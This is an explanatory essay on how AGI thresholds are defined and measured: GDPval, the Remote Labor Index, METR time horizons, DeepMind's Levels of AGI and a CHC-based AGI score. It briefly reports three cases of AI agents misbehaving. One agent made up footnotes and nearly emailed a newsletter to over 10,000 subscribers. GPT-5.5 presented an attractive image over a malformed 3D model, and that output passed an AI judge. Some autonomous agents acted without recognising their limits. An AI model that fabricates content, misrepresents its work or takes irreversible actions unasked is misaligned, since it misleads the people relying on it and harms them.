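The gap between the two benchmarks is widest for GPT-5.2, which matched professionals on GDPval but succeeded on only 2.5% of projects in the Remote Labor Index. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* attributes such differences to the content and context of the tasks. GDPval has a lot of writing and analysis, which language models do well. The Remote Labor Index has much more design, video, audio and 3D work, and a single corrupted file or inconsistent drawing can cause a project to fail. A claim that AI "matches professionals" therefore means little unless it specifies the tasks.

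The pass rate also depends on who grades the projects. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that agreed with people about earlier models, but it passed GPT-5.5 on 17.9% of projects, while human judges had passed it on 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was malformed. A judge had to open the 3D file to catch this.

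The ordinary tools would all score zero on both benchmarks, because none can read a brief and produce the work. An adult would probably do very badly on the Remote Labor Index, which compares the AI with a different specialist on each project, because one person would have to design jewelry, mix audio and draw floor plans. Fable 5.2 may already beat any individual across the whole set, even though the freelancers as a group are still well ahead.

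### Finishing a project and holding a job

Even a perfect score on these benchmarks wouldn't show that an AI could hold a job. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that require talking to the client or working in a team, and they ensured that every brief contained enough information to finish the work. In an ordinary job, finding out what the client wants is often the hard part, and workers rarely get everything they need beforehand.

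Mistakes also have different consequences at work than on a benchmark. For the Epoch AI article, the researcher Anson Ho gave AI agents three of his own tasks in early 2026, and they failed all three. One was to move a finished article to a newsletter site. The agent copied the text, made up the footnotes and at one point held the cursor over the button that would have sent the result to more than 10,000 subscribers. A benchmark would record one failure whether or not the agent pressed the button, but pressing it would have been much worse for Ho's employer.

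Ho also points out that jobs change when part of them becomes automatic. If an AI wrote better podcast questions than he and his colleagues could, they would spend their time asking good follow-ups during the conversation. Spreadsheets changed jobs in the same way on a larger scale. He thinks people will expect automation too soon if they reduce a job to one task and predict when AI will do that task.

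Epoch has since turned his experiment into a regular test, in which staff judge AI's work on tasks such as graphic design and research planning by the standards they apply to each other. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements. The share of tasks they completed may be lower, because a report that meets two thirds of its requirements may be unusable. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) then tested six models, including the two newer ones in the title, and none met the standard for an employee.

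The phrase "drop-in remote worker" sets the threshold at the whole job. Todd credits it to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and explains it as an AI that a company could hire for almost any remote job, including scientific research. "Drop-in" suggests that the company wouldn't have to reorganize first, as factories did for the electric motor. The ordinary tools all fail this condition. The adult also fails it if "almost any" means doing all those jobs well on the first day, but could learn many of them with the usual training. A fairer condition would give the AI the same training period.

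The obvious way to test whether a system can replace workers is to give it a trial period, as employers already do with people. Several companies could put it into different jobs for six months, with ordinary managers and real clients, and then decide whether to keep it. That would cost far more than a benchmark, and the system might be obsolete before the trial ended. But a developer would find it hard to train a system for the trial without also making it good at the jobs.

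## The length of task a system can finish alone

A trial period tests whether a worker can make progress for months without much help. Some researchers have turned that idea into a scale that measures systems by the length of task they can finish alone. A threshold for AGI is then a point on that scale, such as a day or a year.

### Richard Ngo's t-AGI

In 2023 the AI researcher Richard Ngo suggested treating AGI as a spectrum and comparing systems with experts who have limited time. Under his definition, a system is a "t-AGI" if it does better than most experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have only time *t* for each one. His examples run from a second to a year:

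| Time *t* | Tasks at which the system must beat experts |
|---|---|
| One second | Answering trivia, recognizing objects in images, spotting ungrammatical sentences |
| One minute | Answering questions about a short text or video, common-sense reasoning, blurring part of a photograph |
| One hour | Sitting exams, writing short articles, diagnosing patients |
| One day | Negotiating business deals, developing apps, reviewing scientific papers |
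| One month | Founding a startup, writing an operating system, becoming proficient in a new field |
| One year | Basically everything |

Ngo measures tasks by time because people find it hard to stay coherent through a long task. He expected this to be a major obstacle for neural networks, which get further from their training examples the longer they work.

He treats a one-year AGI as nearly complete because longer projects can almost always be split into parts that can be done without knowing the whole. His example is the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which took Andrew Wiles about seven years. But much of Wiles's work was finding out which results he needed to prove, and a mathematician given that list would have had a much easier job. A one-year AGI could still complete the project if it could make the plan in under a year and revise it when parts failed. That seems likely for most projects,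 though nobody has tested it.

Ordinary tools fail even the one-second test. A smartphone comes closest because it has apps that identify plants and correct grammar, but no app covers Ngo's question of what happens when someone pushes a string. A chess engine beats experts at chess no matter how much time they have, but chess is only one task.

The adult's result depends on how long the system itself gets, which Ngo mostly sets aside. An adult with one minute would lose to experts with one minute on most tasks, but an adult with a week would usually beat them and so could count as a one-minute AGI. Nobody lives long enough to beat experts in most fields if those experts get a year each.

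Ngo judged in 2023 that existing systems were one-second AGIs and close to being one-minute AGIs. He relied on his own impressions, because no one had a list of "most cognitive tasks" to test the systems on.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR has a measured version of the idea, although it covers far fewer kinds of task. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that a system completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

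1. **Collect tasks.** The suite that METR used for most of 2026 has about 230, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest takes a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours.
2. **Time skilled people.** METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so that one hour and four hours average to two. If it has no reliable times, it uses an estimate.
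3. **Run the model.** The model attempts each task several times, inside a harness that gives it tools, and each attempt passes or fails.
4. **Fit a curve.** The curve relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time, so going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from four to eight.
5. **Read off the length at 50%.** This is the 50% time horizon.

The curve in step 4 is p = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t))), where p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon and b is the slope. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half. The larger b is, the faster p falls as tasks get longer.

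An 80% chance of success means odds of four to one, which the curve reaches when b(log₂ h − log₂ t) equals ln 4, or about 1.39. Solving for t gives an 80% horizon of h × 2^(−ln 4/b). METR (2026) writes an equivalent formula with natural logarithms, which changes the units of the slope.

Suppose a system has a 50% horizon of 8 hours and a slope of 0.6. Dividing 1.39 by 0.6 gives 2.31, so the 80% horizon is 2.31 halvings below 8 hours, or about 1.6 hours. The same curve gives these horizons at other success rates:

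| Success rate | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 8 hours |
| 80% | 1.6 hours |
| 90% | 38 minutes |
| 95% | 16 minutes |
| 99% | 2.4 minutes |

A slope near 0.6 is realistic. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, which implies a slope just under 0.6.

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), considers a simpler model, in which an agent has the same chance of failing for each minute a human would need to do the task. The 80% horizon would then always be about a third of the 50% horizon. GPT-5's 80% horizon was less than a fifth of its 50% horizon, which suggests that it failed short tasks more often than a constant failure rate would predict.

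### From two hours to a working week

The original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), put the 50% horizon of the best models, such as OpenAI's o3, at around 110 minutes. The horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. If the trend continued and carried over to real software work, AI would be able to do many month-long software tasks within five years.

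By early 2026, METR was running out of tasks that the models usually failed. It estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, had a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of a little over an hour. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's range for the 50% figure ran from 5 to 66 hours. A test can't put an upper limit on a model's ability unless it includes tasks that the model usually fails, and none of METR's tasks was longer than 30 hours.

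In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, puts the 50% horizon on the new chart at about 16 hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at 4 hours.

Near the limit of the task suite, the results also depend heavily on how METR analyzes them. When METR scored Opus 4.6 as if it had passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though this hypothetical model was strictly better. This happens because failures on very easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, which extends it to longer tasks. Leaving out the public tasks cut the horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on those tasks, and METR suspects that the drop mostly reflects how much a few tasks can change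 the estimate.

METR released a new suite with much longer tasks in November 2026, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, as Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports. (Faisal doesn't give a success rate for the week, though METR's headline figures are normally at 50%.)

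Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, which can be far off. In the older suite, METR found that about 80% of estimates were within a factor of four of the true time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere between about 17 and 92 hours. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The measure is therefore better suited to tracking progress than to deciding whether a system has reached a particular task length.

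### Why the clock measures human time

METR says a time horizon is not the length of time an AI can run without supervision, though people often read it that way. A threshold based on unsupervised running time would admit very simple software. A program that converts a large archive of videos from one format to another can run unattended for weeks, and moving it to a faster computer would lower its score because it would finish sooner.

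Measuring tasks by human time fixes that problem but creates another. As Ord notes, some tasks that take people an extremely long time are quick for AI. A calculator can also save someone days of arithmetic, and a spreadsheet can save an office weeks. If the test contained only arithmetic, both would have very long time horizons.

METR excludes some of these cases by requiring each task to be a coherent piece of work that can't easily be split up. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A search engine that saves someone days of looking for one sentence in a huge text hasn't completed a long task either, because many people could each search a part.

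The rule still lets in some narrow programs. In the 19th century, William Shanks spent years calculating pi to 707 decimal places (only the first 527 were correct). He couldn't have split the work by giving each digit to a different helper, but a short computer program can now do the whole calculation in under a second. A game of correspondence chess can last for months, and each move depends on the earlier ones, but a chess engine wins easily. These systems fail only if the test also includes many different kinds of task. A time horizon can therefore be a threshold for AGI only if someone has already decided separately which tasks count.

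### What METR's tasks leave out

METR's tasks cover a wide range of software work but little else. In follow-up work on other fields, METR found similar growth but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. A system could have a horizon of a week in programming but only minutes in another field. An average would hide this difference, while requiring the same length in every field would make the result depend on the system's weakest field. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index give different results for the same models for much the same reason.

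The tasks are also unusually tidy, because a computer has to score them. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of differences from real work. The tasks don't involve other people or agents, few of them limit resources, and very few penalize mistakes. Witkin concludes that the results are almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers. That goes too far, since finishing a week-long programming task is a real ability even if most jobs are messier. But METR's original study did find that AI does worse on messier tasks.

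OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October, on tasks from its own researchers' work, the company's agents succeeded at 46% of those that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. That suggests a 50% horizon of roughly two hours, compared with a week on METR's suite. Success also varied greatly with the kind of work. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

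Naam makes a similar comparison at 80% success and gets horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for badly specified tasks, and 9 minutes at Google. He calculates that extrapolating from METR's chart gives estimates 33 and 41 times higher, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR times contractors who are new to each project, and Naam reports estimates that a specialist might be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold difference would leave a factor of three or four, and untidy work is the obvious explanation for the rest.

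For its November update, METR also tested models on tasks that need judgment. In one, models designed new AI tests for METR to use, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while every model a year earlier had been clearly below it. METR has too few such tasks to calculate a horizon for judgment yet.

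### How often the system must succeed

Marcus objects that a 50% success rate is an arbitrary and low bar, and that reliability has been the main weakness of generative AI. He's right that the choice of rate matters, because the system with an 8-hour horizon at 50% has a horizon of 1.6 hours at 80%.

How much reliability people need depends partly on whether they can check the result. A programmer with good automatic tests can use a system that fails half the time, because the tests catch the failures. Without checks, a system that succeeds at each task 50% of the time will finish a project of five consecutive tasks about 3% of the time, assuming the failures are independent. At 80% per task, it will finish about 33% of the time.

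Trying again helps less than the 50% figure suggests. METR tested GPT-5 on tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, which is close to the model's horizon. It found that GPT-5 always passed about a third of these tasks, always failed about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Even with unlimited attempts and a perfect way to recognize success, GPT-5 would probably have finished only about two thirds.

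Many jobs require much more than 80% reliability. A payroll clerk who paid one employee in five the wrong amount would soon be fired. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result. The 2.4 minutes in the table above therefore comes only from the formula, and a real system could do much better or worse. A threshold that requires 99% reliability on long tasks might be sensible, but no one can currently check whether a system meets it.

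### Whether any length is a natural threshold

The usual thresholds for task length come from the working calendar. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) uses a workday of 8 hours, a week of 40, a month of 167 and a year of 2,000. These thresholds are easy to understand, but there's no reason to expect a system to become different in kind when the longest task it can finish alone goes from 39 hours to 40.

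Difficulty for AI doesn't rise evenly with task length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's results for 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as those taking 30. Beyond that, difficulty rose steadily with length. Raising a system's limit from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A threshold of ten minutes would be a particularly bad choice, because a slight improvement could take a system well past it.

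Ngo's one-year threshold has the best argument, since it depends on how projects divide up and not just on the calendar. If the horizon is now 40 hours and keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach 2,000 hours, or one working year, in about 20 months, in the middle of 2028. At the older rate of seven months, that would take until early 2030. Either way, the system would have a one-year horizon on tidy software tasks, at the same success rate as the 40-hour figure, which is far short of beating experts at basically everything.

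Another measure is METR's proposed "expenditure horizon", which The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes as the budget at which an AI and a person would achieve the same improvement. The AI is better value below that budget and the person above it. The measure doesn't require choosing a success rate, because failed attempts add to the cost. METR tried it on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where people spent roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300.

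This crossing point is less arbitrary than a week or a year, but it depends on prices. If the cost of running a model fell by half, its expenditure horizon could rise without any change in what it can do. A purer measure of capability would be the task length at which people and AI, given the same tasks, fail equally often. METR's current method can't measure this because it times people only on successful attempts.

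## Levels of performance and generality

Unlike METR's time horizons, Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" framework rates systems on both how well they do tasks and how many kinds they can do. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues set it out in *Position* (2024), which they first posted in 2023 and last revised in September 2025. They are among the few people to say where calculators, chess engines and chatbots belong.

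### Six principles

The authors went through nine earlier definitions, from the Turing test to OpenAI's charter, and took six principles from them:

1. **Capabilities, not processes.** A system qualifies by what it can do. It doesn't have to be conscious or think the way people do.
2. **Generality and performance.** It must do many kinds of task and do them well.
3. **Cognitive and metacognitive tasks, not physical ones.** A robot body makes a system more general but isn't required. Metacognitive abilities, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help, are.
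4. **Potential, not deployment.** Showing that a system can do the work is enough, even if the law or safety concerns keep anyone from using it.
5. **Ecological validity.** Tests should resemble things people actually value, even if that makes them harder to score.
6. **A path, not an endpoint.** Several levels are more useful than a single finish line, as with self-driving cars.

The rule about potential excludes any threshold based on actual profit or growth. The rule about performance is partly a response to the researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, who argued in 2023 that chatbots were already AGI because they could attempt so many things. Morris and colleagues reply that a model whose code isn't reliably correct doesn't perform well enough yet.

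### The grid

The framework has six levels of performance (or capability) and two of generality, narrow and general. From Level 2 up, the performance levels use percentiles to compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill.

| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Not rated | Calculator software, compilers | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
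| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile | Siri, IBM's Watson | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, the Go program AlphaGo | None yet |
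| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | The chess engine Stockfish, the protein model AlphaFold | None yet (this would be superintelligence) |

A system's level is the minimum it reaches on most tasks, so a Competent AGI could still be superhuman at a few.

The chess engine Stockfish gets the highest performance rating but still isn't AGI, because getting better at chess doesn't make it general. A calculator beats everyone at long division, so on performance alone it belongs at the same level as Stockfish. "Levels of AGI" puts it at Level 0 because the paper doesn't count calculators as AI. That seems to be a judgment about how a calculator works, which would conflict with the paper's first principle. The calculator is narrow at either level, so the choice doesn't affect whether it qualifies as AGI. A spreadsheet and a search engine that only finds pages are also narrow.

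The label "AGI" begins at Level 1, so the 2023 version of ChatGPT already counted as an "Emerging AGI". Anyone who wants a threshold has to choose a level. *Levels of AGI* suggests that "Competent AGI" best matches many earlier definitions, while OpenAI's charter is closer to "Exceptional AGI". Some of the disagreement over whether AGI has arrived is about which level should be called AGI.

An adult rates surprisingly low on this scale, as under OpenAI's charter, because each person is skilled at only a few kinds of work. A good translator may be unskilled at programming or reading X-rays, and so would probably be rated Emerging overall, the same as ChatGPT in 2023. "Levels of AGI" notes that people are generally intelligent even though their abilities are uneven, and gives this as a reason not to require a pass on every task. But the translator would have to be excused from far more than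 a few tasks to get a higher rating.

### Most tasks on which list

Morris and colleagues don't supply a list of tasks or settle what share of tasks a system must pass. They are a little inconsistent about that share, since they define the levels by performance on "most" tasks but expect the eventual requirement to be "a very high percentage".

The result would also depend on how finely the list divides each ability. Suppose a system does well at writing, translation, arithmetic and programming but badly at navigating a building and running a long project. It passes four tasks out of six. If the testers split navigation into five tasks, it passes four out of ten, although the system hasn't changed. Weighting the tasks by importance would help, but someone would have to choose the weights.

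Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to having only two grades of generality. They use five, according to Lassiter and Bent, based on how wide a range of tasks an agent has mastered. Five grades describe intermediate systems better, but they still require a list of tasks.

The smartphone is a system of this kind. The framework describes narrow AI as handling a "clearly scoped task or set of tasks", and a phone with a million apps available covers an enormous set. The objection that a bundle of separate programs can't be general is about process, and Burnell and colleagues, who include some of the same DeepMind researchers, point out that the brain has modules too.

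The requirement to learn new skills excludes the phone if it is compulsory. "Levels of AGI" calls metacognitive abilities "key prerequisites" for generality, but lists as an open question whether a system must always pass metacognitive tasks. If learning were only one task among hundreds, a phone with enough apps could fail it and still do most of the others.

When a phone's owner installs an app, the phone gains a skill, but the programmer did the learning. A fair test would give the phone and a temporary worker the same written instructions for a new office procedure. The worker would probably complete the procedure, while the phone couldn't begin it.

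A strict version of the requirement would also exclude chatbots. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, complained in February 2026 that models are "kind of frozen and put out into the world", according to Observer's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026). But the framework classes ChatGPT as general, so it presumably requires only something weaker, such as picking up a procedure from instructions within one conversation. That weaker requirement still excludes the phone.

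### Why autonomy has its own scale

Morris and colleagues rate autonomy separately, by how people and the AI divide the work:

| Autonomy level | Division of work | Example | General AI likely to make it possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | The person does everything | Sketching with a pencil | None needed |
| 1: Tool | The person is in control and automates minor steps | Using a search engine | None needed |
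| 2: Consultant | The AI does substantial work when asked | Summarizing documents | Emerging AGI |
| 3: Collaborator | Both set goals and share tasks | Training against a chess program | Competent AGI |
| 4: Expert | The AI leads and the person gives feedback | Using AI to make scientific discoveries | Expert AGI |
| 5: Agent | The AI works on its own | A fully autonomous personal assistant | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence |

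"Levels of AGI" rates autonomy separately from capability because greater capability makes more autonomy possible but doesn't oblige anyone to allow it. Even after cars can drive themselves anywhere, a student taking a driving test will need to drive one manually. If autonomy were part of the main rating, a company could lower an AGI's level by requiring a person to press a button before each action, and a regulator would see a lower rating even though the system's abilities hadn't changed.

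"AI as a tool" therefore describes how people use a system, and they could use a superhuman system that way. Being "only a tool" may be a good reason to deny that a model meets the definition in OpenAI's charter, which requires high autonomy, but it isn't evidence about the model's level on DeepMind's grid. However, being able to work alone for a week is an ability, whether or not anyone permits it. It would count towards a model's level on the grid only if the missing list of tasks included week-long ones.

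The last column of the table predicted that full autonomy would need at least Exceptional AGI. This hasn't held up very well, since people already let much weaker agents act without approving each step. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes agents that sent email, ran commands and managed files by themselves but couldn't reliably recognize when a task was beyond them. They would still fall short of Level 5, which assumes that a fully autonomous AI knows when to consult people.

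*Agents of Chaos* puts those agents at Level 2 of a different scale, Mirsky's six-level one, where Level 2 means carrying out well-defined sub-tasks alone. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use a third scale, adapted from the one for self-driving cars, where Level 2 means a person must stay ready to take over at any time. The term "Level 2 autonomy" is therefore unclear unless the speaker names the scale.

### Which people to compare with

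Morris and colleagues illustrate "skilled adults" with English writing, for which an AI should be compared only with adults who are literate and fluent in English. That group includes hundreds of millions of people who never write for a living, so by this standard a model could be Competent at writing without being nearly good enough to write for a newspaper. Todd reads "skilled adults" more strictly, as the specialists an employer would hire.

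Other researchers have chosen different groups:

- Hendrycks and colleagues use a "well-educated adult", a phrase that doesn't specify how much education, or in what.
- Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to finishing high school in the United States. They want a wide range of people, but they also want knowledge that people usually get from schooling.
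- Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, define AGI as roughly median human ability on most cognitive tasks and equate this with "Competent AGI". But the median human is a much lower standard than the median skilled adult. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, is an author of both papers.
- LEAP, a forecasting panel, requires a system to outperform the top 10% of experts on 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost, as Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, reports.

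The American Invitational Mathematics Examination shows how much the choice matters. It has 15 questions, and *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) gives the entrants' average score as 6.24, with a standard deviation of 3.5. An AI system that answers five questions correctly is about 0.35 standard deviations below that average ((5 − 6.24) / 3.5 ≈ −0.35), which is the 36th percentile if scores follow a bell curve.

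| Comparison group | Typical score | Verdict on a system that scores 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Adults with upper secondary education | Probably 0 or 1 | Far above the median |
| A "well-educated adult" | Perhaps 1 for a historian and 5 for an engineer | Depends on the degree |
| People with the skill (here, the entrants) | 6.24 | Below the median, so not Competent |
| The top 10% of entrants | About 10.7 or higher | Not close |

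The first two scores are guesses, because ordinary adults don't take this exam. The entrants are mostly teenagers who qualified through an earlier contest, so they only roughly represent skilled adults. The same five answers could be rated brilliant or mediocre, depending on the comparison group.

A standard based on a comparison group can also be one that few of the group's members meet. Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten broad faculties and describe a system that scores above the sample's median on all of them. If the faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would do that. People who are strong in one faculty tend to be strong in others, so the true share is surely higher, but probably still a minority. A threshold meant for an ordinary adult to pass would have to allow some weak areas.

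### Calculators, reference works and time

The exam lasts three hours and forbids calculators. Many of its questions would be much easier for someone who could write a short computer program to check every possibility. In the comments under Todd's article, a reader raises a general objection to human baselines, arguing that any comparison is arbitrary because human ability varies by orders of magnitude with the tools and time people get. A mathematician can do far more with pencil and paper than without them, and much more again with mathematical software.

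DeepMind's researchers haven't settled on whether the people they compare AI with should have tools. Morris and colleagues leave the choice open and suggest it may depend on the task. For instance, to decide whether a self-driving car is safe enough, they would probably compare it with a driver who has modern safety aids, since that is the realistic alternative. The 2026 paper on jaggedness uses unaided people for simplicity, while Burnell and colleagues would at least give people the same tools as the AI.

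Ordinary software looks too capable when it is compared with people who have no tools. A search engine easily beats an unaided adult on a history quiz, and a spreadsheet beats one at adding up a year of receipts. Neither has any advantage over an adult who can use both. So there is a good case for letting people use everyday tools in the comparison.

The technology that people may use in the comparison has to be limited. Genewein and colleagues point out that people with access to any technology could in theory match a superintelligence by first building one. A person who could consult the AI under test could also copy its answers, so no AI could outperform them. The researchers avoid this by measuring AGI against the performance of today's individuals. For superintelligence, they compare the system with large groups of experts who work for ten years with the technology of 2010.

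A similar cutoff would work for AGI. Testers could give people a computer, reference works and ordinary software from a set year, such as 2020, and as much time as a professional would normally take. The year would be somewhat arbitrary, but results could still be compared as long as every test used the same one, just as runners can compare marathon times even though the distance is arbitrary.

### Attempts to measure the levels

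"Levels of AGI" includes no benchmark and describes its placement of systems as approximate. It calls for a "living" test to which people would keep adding tasks. DeepMind has since published methods for comparing AI systems' performance with people's, but it hasn't used them to give any system an overall level.

The jaggedness paper treats a system's level as a floor of general ability, which some skills can far exceed. It measures each skill as in the exam example, by subtracting the human average from the system's score and dividing by the human standard deviation. On this scale, the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles are 0, 1.28 and 2.33.

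Morris and colleagues work through two tasks. On the mathematics exam, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 13.2, 1.99 standard deviations above the entrants, which would rate it Expert. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, it scored 41% against a human average of 64.2%, well below Competent. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 75% on the puzzles, enough for Competent, and almost reached Exceptional in mathematics. The researchers present this only as an illustration. The two results aren't really on the same scale, because the models are compared with experts in mathematics but with people in general on the puzzles.

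The top level, better than every human, may be impossible to confirm by sampling. Testers can estimate a 99th percentile from a large group, but the group probably doesn't include the best person. Burnell and colleagues prefer the 99th percentile partly because it is hard to say how uncertain an estimate of the maximum is.

Legg suggested a different kind of test in Google DeepMind's podcast interview *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025). He calls a system "minimal AGI" if it can do the cognitive tasks that people typically can. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, the system would first have to pass a large set of such tasks. Teams of people with full access to its workings would then search for weak points for months, and the system would pass only if they found none. This test would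 be much harder to game than a fixed exam, but it might be too strict, because a team that studied almost any adult for months would find some ordinary task that the adult does badly.

### The levels people give to current systems

DeepMind's published rating for the leading chatbots is still "Emerging", even in the 2025 revision, but the reasons for it date from September 2023. DeepMind then rated the models "Competent" at short essays and simple programming but only "Emerging" at most other things, including mathematics, which is now one of their greatest strengths. Todd also rated current systems "Emerging" in early 2026, because he thought they were worse than almost all people at running projects that last more than a couple of days, at visual navigation and at learning from long experience.

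Hassabis gave similar reasons in February 2026, when he said AGI was five to eight years away. Das reports in *Modern systems good but inconsistent* that Hassabis also said general models play chess "almost at amateur levels". Genewein and colleagues write that current models are superhuman in many respects but "not yet general enough".

*Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reports that DeepMind was calling AGI close by September. Legg still thought it was too early to declare that AGI had arrived, even after the release of GPT-6 Astra, and kept his 50% estimate for minimal AGI by 2028, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. Inc. Russia reports that he has since raised it to 65%, after a series of scientific results that included a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. LEAP's median date for its own version of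 AGI is 2050. The forecasters are different people, but much of the gap is probably because LEAP's version requires AI to match top experts instead of typical adults.

The research firm Forrester uses the word "competent" for the newest systems, but in its *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, competent AGI is the first of four stages and means working effectively "within a specific domain under close supervision". On DeepMind's grid, a system that could do only that would be narrow.

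## Cognitive profiles and the AGI score

DeepMind's levels depend on a list of tasks that its researchers never supplied. Hendrycks and colleagues published such a list in October 2025. They define an AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They measure this with tasks like the ones psychologists give to people and report the result as an "AGI score" from 0% to 100%. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%.

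### Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory

The tasks follow Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which underlies almost all the major intelligence tests. Psychologists developed it through factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. For example, if people who remember long strings of digits also remember long lists of words, but are only slightly better than other people at judging musical rhythm, then the two memory tests probably draw on one ability and the rhythm test on another.

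Raymond Cattell and John Horn used such results to separate reasoning about new problems from accumulated knowledge, and later added other abilities. In 1993 John Carroll published a reanalysis of more than 400 data sets, in which he arranged abilities in three layers. CHC theory merges their work, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing in the middle, and more than 80 narrow abilities, such as scanning a picture for a shape, at the bottom.

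*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists 16 broad abilities from a 2009 version by Kevin McGrew, one of the 33 people who wrote the AGI definition. The abilities include smell, touch and several kinds of movement. Hendrycks and colleagues leave most of these out because they want to measure the mind rather than its sensors and motors. They regroup the rest into ten abilities, each worth 10% of the score.

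### How a system earns points

The definition isn't a fixed exam. Hendrycks and colleagues describe each task, give a few examples and often name a benchmark with a pass mark, but anyone can grade a system with the best tests available at the time. The standards vary a lot:

- **Science (2%).** A system gets 1% for top grades in physics, chemistry or biology on the Advanced Placement exams, which American high school students take for college credit. It gets 2% if it manages this in two of the subjects.
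- **Finding rules (4%).** Testers use Raven's matrices, puzzles in which the solver works out the missing piece of a pattern. A system gets nothing if it does worse than the median person, half the points from the 50th percentile and all of them from the 90th. It does the puzzles both as pictures and as descriptions in words, for 2% each.
- **Long-term memory storage (10%).** The system might read a short story or learn a cipher. Testers ask about it in a new session, after at least 48 hours' worth of other experiences.
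- **Made-up facts (4%).** The system must make up answers to fewer than 5% of the questions in SimpleQA, a benchmark of very specific facts, without searching the internet.
- **Speed (10%).** On each of ten simple tasks, the system must be at least as fast as the average well-educated adult. Any time it spends "thinking" counts against it.

This is harder to game than a public benchmark, because a developer can't train a system on questions that testers haven't written yet. But two honest graders can reach different totals, a disadvantage that Hendrycks and colleagues accept.

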